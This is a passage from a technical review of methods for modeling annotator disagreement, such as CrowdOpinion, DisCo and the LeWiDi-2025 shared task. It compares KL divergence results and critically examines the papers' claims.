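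The problem grows with the number of labels. If opinion were evenly spread over ten emotions and four annotators each chose one, even a perfect prediction would score about 1.12. Some of the 1.987 score on GoEmotions is therefore probably unavoidable, but the published results don't show how much.

Comparisons between models are still fair. Sampling noise adds the same expected amount to every model's score because the observed distribution comes first in the formula, so over enough posts the model closest to the population should still get the best score. However, the scores don't show how close that model is, and a small difference between models may be due to chance.

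With more annotators, researchers can hold some back for testing. When Kohli trained on labels from 80 of the 100 annotators and tested against the other 20, the KL divergence was 0.171, compared with 0.136 when all 100 were used for both. Nobody in these studies tested CrowdOpinion in a comparable way, for example by pooling five labels per item and scoring the predictions against the other 95.

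KL divergence is also a weak test of whether a model preserves minority views, because it largely depends on the share of the most common label. In Kohli's experiment, ten labels per item gave 91 percent of the possible improvement in KL divergence, but only 74 percent of the improvement in identifying which items people disagreed about. Identifying those items took 20 to 50 labels per item, more than CrowdOpinion's hired annotators supplied.

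Weerasooriya and colleagues hope that better predictions of minority opinion will help platforms decide which posts to remove, but they warn that methods for identifying marginalized voices "can also aid in selective censorship". A platform that can predict which posts matter to a small group could hide those posts instead of protecting them.

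## Predicting each annotator's answer with DisCo

CrowdOpinion uses the number of annotators who chose each label but not their identities. If the two people who called the cooking post offensive call most posts offensive, their answers reflect their own habits more than the post's content. DisCo, short for "Distribution from Context", is a neural network that can learn such habits because it is trained on pairs of an item and an annotator. For a new item, it predicts how every annotator in its training data would answer and averages the predictions.

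### A forerunner that grouped annotators

Weerasoriya, Ororbia and Homan (2021), in *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators*, began with a Bayesian model that sorts both items and annotators into hidden groups. Each combination of an item group k and an annotator group l has its own label distribution, Θₖₗ, and every answer is a random draw from the distribution for its combination. The population distribution for an item in group k is then

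Σ Ωₗ Θₖₗ,

where Ωₗ is the share of annotators in group l and the sum runs over all annotator groups. Suppose a quarter of annotators are strict and call teasing posts offensive 70 percent of the time, while the rest do so 20 percent of the time. The estimate for a teasing post is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 32.5 percent offensive, even if all five of its own annotators happened to be strict.

DisCo estimates a distribution of opinion, although the researchers described their goal as learning "ground truth labels", which sounds like Dawid and Skene's search for one true answer.

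Grouping the annotators as well as the items didn't help. In *Improving Label Quality by Joint Probabilistic Modeling of Items and Annotators*, Weerasooriya, Ororbia and Homan (2022) report KL divergences of 0.538, 0.624 and 0.951 on the three Jobs questions for the better of two ways of fitting the model. Grouping only the items gave 0.460, 0.514 and 0.888, where lower is better. In the 2021 paper they suspected overfitting, which is plausible because each Jobs question has 20,000 answers from 1,185 people, or about 17 per person, and only half of the tweets were used for training.

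The 2021 paper also included a neural network with the same purpose, which performed better than both kinds of grouping, scoring 0.408, 0.501 and 0.864. This network became DisCo in 2023.

### Three predictions from one pair

DisCo starts with a list of numbers xₘ that represents item m. For posts, these are the same kind of 384 numbers that CrowdOpinion uses. Annotator n is a list aₙ with a 1 in position n and zeros everywhere else. The network multiplies each by a table of learned weights:

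z_I = W_I xₘ and z_A = W_A aₙ.

Since aₙ contains a single 1, the second multiplication selects column n of W_A, which is the only information DisCo uses about the annotator.

The network joins z_I and z_A end to end and passes them through two more layers to get a combined list, z_E. From z_E it makes three predictions, each in the form of a label distribution:

- the label this annotator will give this item
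- the distribution of all annotators' labels for this item
- the distribution of this annotator's labels over all items

Training reduces the sum of three errors. The first is the negative logarithm of the probability that DisCo assigned to the annotator's actual answer. The other two are KL divergences between observed and predicted distributions, one for the item and one for the annotator.

Suppose an annotator called the cooking post offensive, and DisCo had given that answer a probability of 0.6. The first error is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. The second is 0.02, because the post's five answers split three to two and DisCo predicted an even split. The third is 0.03, because the annotator calls 70 percent of all posts harmless and DisCo predicted 80 percent. The total is 0.56.

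Only the first output is needed for prediction, and the other two are meant to improve training. All three depend on z_E, so during training, an error about the item as a whole or the annotator's general habits also changes the values used to predict the individual answer. Weerasooriya and colleagues believe this helps when labels are sparse.

### Averaging over the training crowd

A new item has no annotators yet, so DisCo pairs it with every column of W_A. Suppose there are three annotators and DisCo predicts (0.9, 0.1), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8) for their answers. The average is (0.5, 0.5). If the user wants a single label, DisCo counts each annotator's most likely answer as one vote, so the second label wins two to one.

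The "population" is therefore the training crowd. Everyone in it counts equally, including people who gave too few answers for DisCo to learn much about them. A crowd can also be too small to represent a wider public. The GoEmotions data have 82 annotators, and LabelMe, a set of labeled photographs, has 59. Even if these were random samples of the public and DisCo predicted every person perfectly, a 60–40 split would have a standard error of 5 or 6 percentage points.

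The same procedure could predict the opinion of a subgroup by leaving out everyone else. If the second and third annotators above belong to one group, its predicted distribution is (0.3, 0.7). Weerasooriya and colleagues proposed this but couldn't test it, because their annotators were anonymous. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an earlier system, Jury Learning, that uses demographic information to predict the votes of a jury whose makeup the user chooses. Annotators can also be grouped by how much they tend to agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) compares models of such groups with models of individual annotators. The annotator groups in the Bayesian model were based on the same idea.

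### Results on seven label sets

Weerasooriya and colleagues tested DisCo on the three Jobs questions, GoEmotions, SBIC, LabelMe and a set of movie reviews. LabelMe annotators chose one of eight kinds of scene, such as forest or street, and the movie review annotators gave ratings from 1 to 10.

The table gives the KL divergence between predicted and observed distributions. The "Raw" and "Pooled" columns are for the network from the CrowdOpinion experiments, trained on unpooled labels and on labels pooled by clustering, respectively. The Dawid–Skene column is for the same network trained on labels from that method. "One output" is DisCo without its two extra outputs. The last column is not in the paper. It is the same equal-shares estimate as in the CrowdOpinion table.

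| Label set | Raw | Pooled | Dawid–Skene | One output | DisCo | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, point of view | 1.092 | 0.458 | 1.042 | 0.425 | 0.420 | 0.86 |
| Jobs, employment status | 1.088 | 0.515 | 1.035 | 0.467 | 0.575 | 1.02 |
| Jobs, job events | 1.462 | 0.887 | 3.197 | 0.855 | 0.900 | 1.49 |
| GoEmotions | 2.011 | 0.707 | 3.247 | 4.119 | 1.089 | 2.47 |
| SBIC | 0.889 | 0.991 | 1.514 | 1.498 | 0.554 | 1.04 |
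| LabelMe | 1.825 | 1.638 | 2.201 | 0.497 | 0.209 | 1.80 |
| Movie reviews | 1.101 | 0.593 | 1.325 | 1.818 | 1.389 | 1.25 |

DisCo performs best on three label sets, with a large lead on SBIC and LabelMe. The extra outputs improve predictions a lot on SBIC, LabelMe and GoEmotions, but worsen them on two of the Jobs questions.

The researchers' summary somewhat overstates DisCo's results. They write that DisCo and pooling were each best on three datasets, but pooling beat DisCo on four of the seven label sets. They also write that DisCo outperformed the other methods that model annotators on every dataset, but Dawid and Skene's method beat it on the movie reviews. The raw network also beat DisCo there, and a model that ignored the review and gave each rating an equal share would too, by the estimate in the last column.

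They explain the mixed results by saying that a prediction needs enough related labels but not too many irrelevant ones, and that pooling wins when there are many label choices. This explanation fits GoEmotions, which has 28 choices, but not the first two Jobs questions. Those questions have the same tweets, the same number of annotators and five choices each, yet DisCo beats pooling on one and loses to it on the other.

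Two of the scores need particular caution. The pooled score of 0.707 on GoEmotions looks too good, because the pools differed from the observed labels by an average of 2.053 before the network learned anything from them. On LabelMe, where DisCo did best, annotators labeled only 1,000 images, but the experiment used a set expanded to 10,000 items by data augmentation, which usually means adding altered copies. The paper doesn't explain whether copies of one image could appear in both the training and test sets, in which case the test would partly measure memorization.

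DisCo's most consistent success is its macro F1, which is the best on all seven label sets. F1 combines how often a predicted label is right with how many of that label's items the model finds. Macro F1 averages this over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. On GoEmotions, DisCo scored 0.767 and the next best model scored 0.203. This is good evidence that DisCo can recognize rare labels, but F1 considers only the top label for each item, so it doesn't measure how well DisCo predicts minority opinion.

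Weerasooriya and colleagues name one dataset, GoEmotions, on which DisCo lost on accuracy. It also lost on movie reviews (48 percent versus 82 for pooling) and very narrowly on SBIC. But the rival figures may be wrong. The raw network's reported accuracy on GoEmotions is 94.2 percent, while its precision, recall and F1 match those of a model that gives every comment the same emotion and is right about 28 percent of the time.

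In further tests on four datasets with two label choices, DisCo had no clear advantage in KL divergence. On tweets that more than 800 people had judged for offensiveness, it did worse, scoring 0.401 against 0.235 for a simple linear classifier that used no information about the annotators. On the other three datasets, the differences were within DisCo's margin of error.

The researchers still suggest that a platform could send posts with nearly even predictions to several human moderators. One of their examples is a joke about goat DNA, for which DisCo predicted 35 percent "intended" to offend and 65 percent "not intended". They chose the examples by looking for close predictions and didn't report how the annotators had answered, so the examples don't show whether DisCo was right.

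### DisCo against CrowdOpinion

Both 2023 papers use all 2,000 Jobs tweets, so their results on this dataset allow the fairest comparison. DisCo did slightly better on point of view (0.420 versus 0.427, where lower is better), while CrowdOpinion did better on employment status (0.499 versus 0.575) and job events (0.823 versus 0.900). However, CrowdOpinion had the advantage of reporting the best of 25 settings, and DisCo's one-output version would have done better than CrowdOpinion on employment status. Knowing who gave each label made little difference, perhaps because the answers to these questions depend little on an annotator's outlook.

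Both papers also use GoEmotions and SBIC. Weerasooriya and colleagues cut both datasets to 2,000 posts for CrowdOpinion, while the DisCo paper lists 54,263 posts for GoEmotions and 45,318 for SBIC. Yet the raw network has exactly the same KL scores on them in both papers. If the DisCo paper reused the scores from the smaller samples, DisCo had far more training data than the baseline it beat.

### The 2025 shared task

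*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task on learning with disagreements, in which every team received the same data and was scored on its predictions for a hidden test set. In the four datasets, annotators had rated sarcasm from 1 to 6, judged whether replies in nine languages were ironic, rated whether two questions were paraphrases, and decided whether one sentence followed from another. Teams could predict each item's label distribution, each annotator's answer, or both.

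*LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025* (Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how Homan's lab entered DisCo in the competition with few changes. It tied for tenth of 15 on distributions and came tenth of 11 on individual answers. Both rankings include two simple baselines from the organizers. The team skipped the sentence dataset, for which the organizers gave it the score of random guessing, but on each of the other three datasets DisCo also scored worse on both tasks than a baseline that always predicted the most frequent distribution or label in the training data.

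After the evaluation closed, the team revised DisCo. They replaced the annotator's identifier with a sentence giving details such as the person's age, gender and nationality, which a language model turned into numbers. They also used better text encoders and tried training losses that match the contest's metrics. The table compares the errors in the predicted distributions, so lower is better. For sarcasm and paraphrases, the error is how far the predicted shares would have to move along the rating scale to match the observed ones. For irony, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares.

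| Method | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.54 | 0.69 | 3.35 |
| Most frequent distribution | 1.17 | 0.52 | 3.23 |
| DisCo as entered | 1.45 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| DisCo revised | 0.87 | 0.45 | 2.21 |
| Winning entry | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.20 |

The revised DisCo is clearly better, and it beats the most-frequent baseline on all three datasets. But the team revised it after the deadline, when they already knew the rankings and what their rivals had done, so this is weaker evidence than a contest result. The revised system was also still poor at detecting irony, finding 116 of 803 ironic cases in the development data, up from 92.

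Sawkar and colleagues did not test their changes separately, so it is hard to tell which one helped. They credit annotator demographics and the new losses, but their list of best settings has a matched loss only for paraphrases. The sarcasm and irony models kept the original KL divergence.

The demographics are also an odd explanation for the improvement on sarcasm, where the average error in predicting individual ratings fell from 33 percent of the scale to 22. The descriptions for that dataset contain only age and gender, so the revised model, unlike the earlier one, can't tell two 26-year-old women apart. The improvement therefore can't come from knowing each person's habits better. The better text encoder is at least as likely to be responsible.

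### Showing a language model an annotator's past answers

The winning entry also predicted each annotator's answer and then averaged the predictions, but it used in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, gave Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, a sample of an annotator's earlier answers and had it predict that person's answer to a new item. The prompts had room for an average of 16 earlier answers for irony and 29 for sarcasm. Sorensen and Choi had already trained the model on more than 40 other datasets and then on each contest dataset.

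They tested the parts separately. With only one earlier answer in the prompt, the error rose from 0.746 to 0.851 on sarcasm and from 1.20 to 2.27 on paraphrases. Removing the demographics made no significant difference except for a slight loss on irony. This makes sense, since a person's past ratings are more direct evidence of how they rate than their age is.

DisCo trains on the same past answers, but it has to compress them into one column of weights. The paraphrase result suggests that this is a poor way to store them. Sorensen and Choi's model was trained with each paraphrase annotator's identifier, yet it still did much worse when the person's answers were not in the prompt. Gemma, prompted without any extra training, scored 0.96 on sarcasm and 0.51 on irony, which beats DisCo as entered but not the revised version.

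The other leaderboard results support DisCo's basic idea more than its design. All three top systems predicted individual answers first and derived distributions from them. The runner-up, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), also showed a language model each annotator's earlier answers. The third-placed team, twinhter, trained a much smaller language model on text-annotator pairs, as DisCo does, and came first on the two datasets with only four annotators. Leonardelli and colleagues note that all three systems also used the annotators' written explanations in those two datasets.

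The contest only partly tests population-level learning, though. To predict each item's distribution of answers, Sorensen and Choi averaged only over the people who had rated that item, whereas DisCo usually averages over all the annotators in its training data. Their approach is sensible when the target is those few raters' answers, but part of DisCo's deficit may come from predicting the answers of a broader group. The contest also had no annotators in the test data who were absent from training. An in-context system could in principle adapt to a new person from a few answers, whereas the original DisCo would have no column for them.

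Modeling annotators may not be necessary for some data. On the irony data, the team PromotionGo tied for first place in predicting distributions without using any information about the annotators. It expanded its training data by paraphrasing and translating the texts, trained directly on the contest's metric, and averaged several models. It scored 0.428, compared with 0.422 for Sorensen and Choi, whose system took 23.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor to predict the irony test set.
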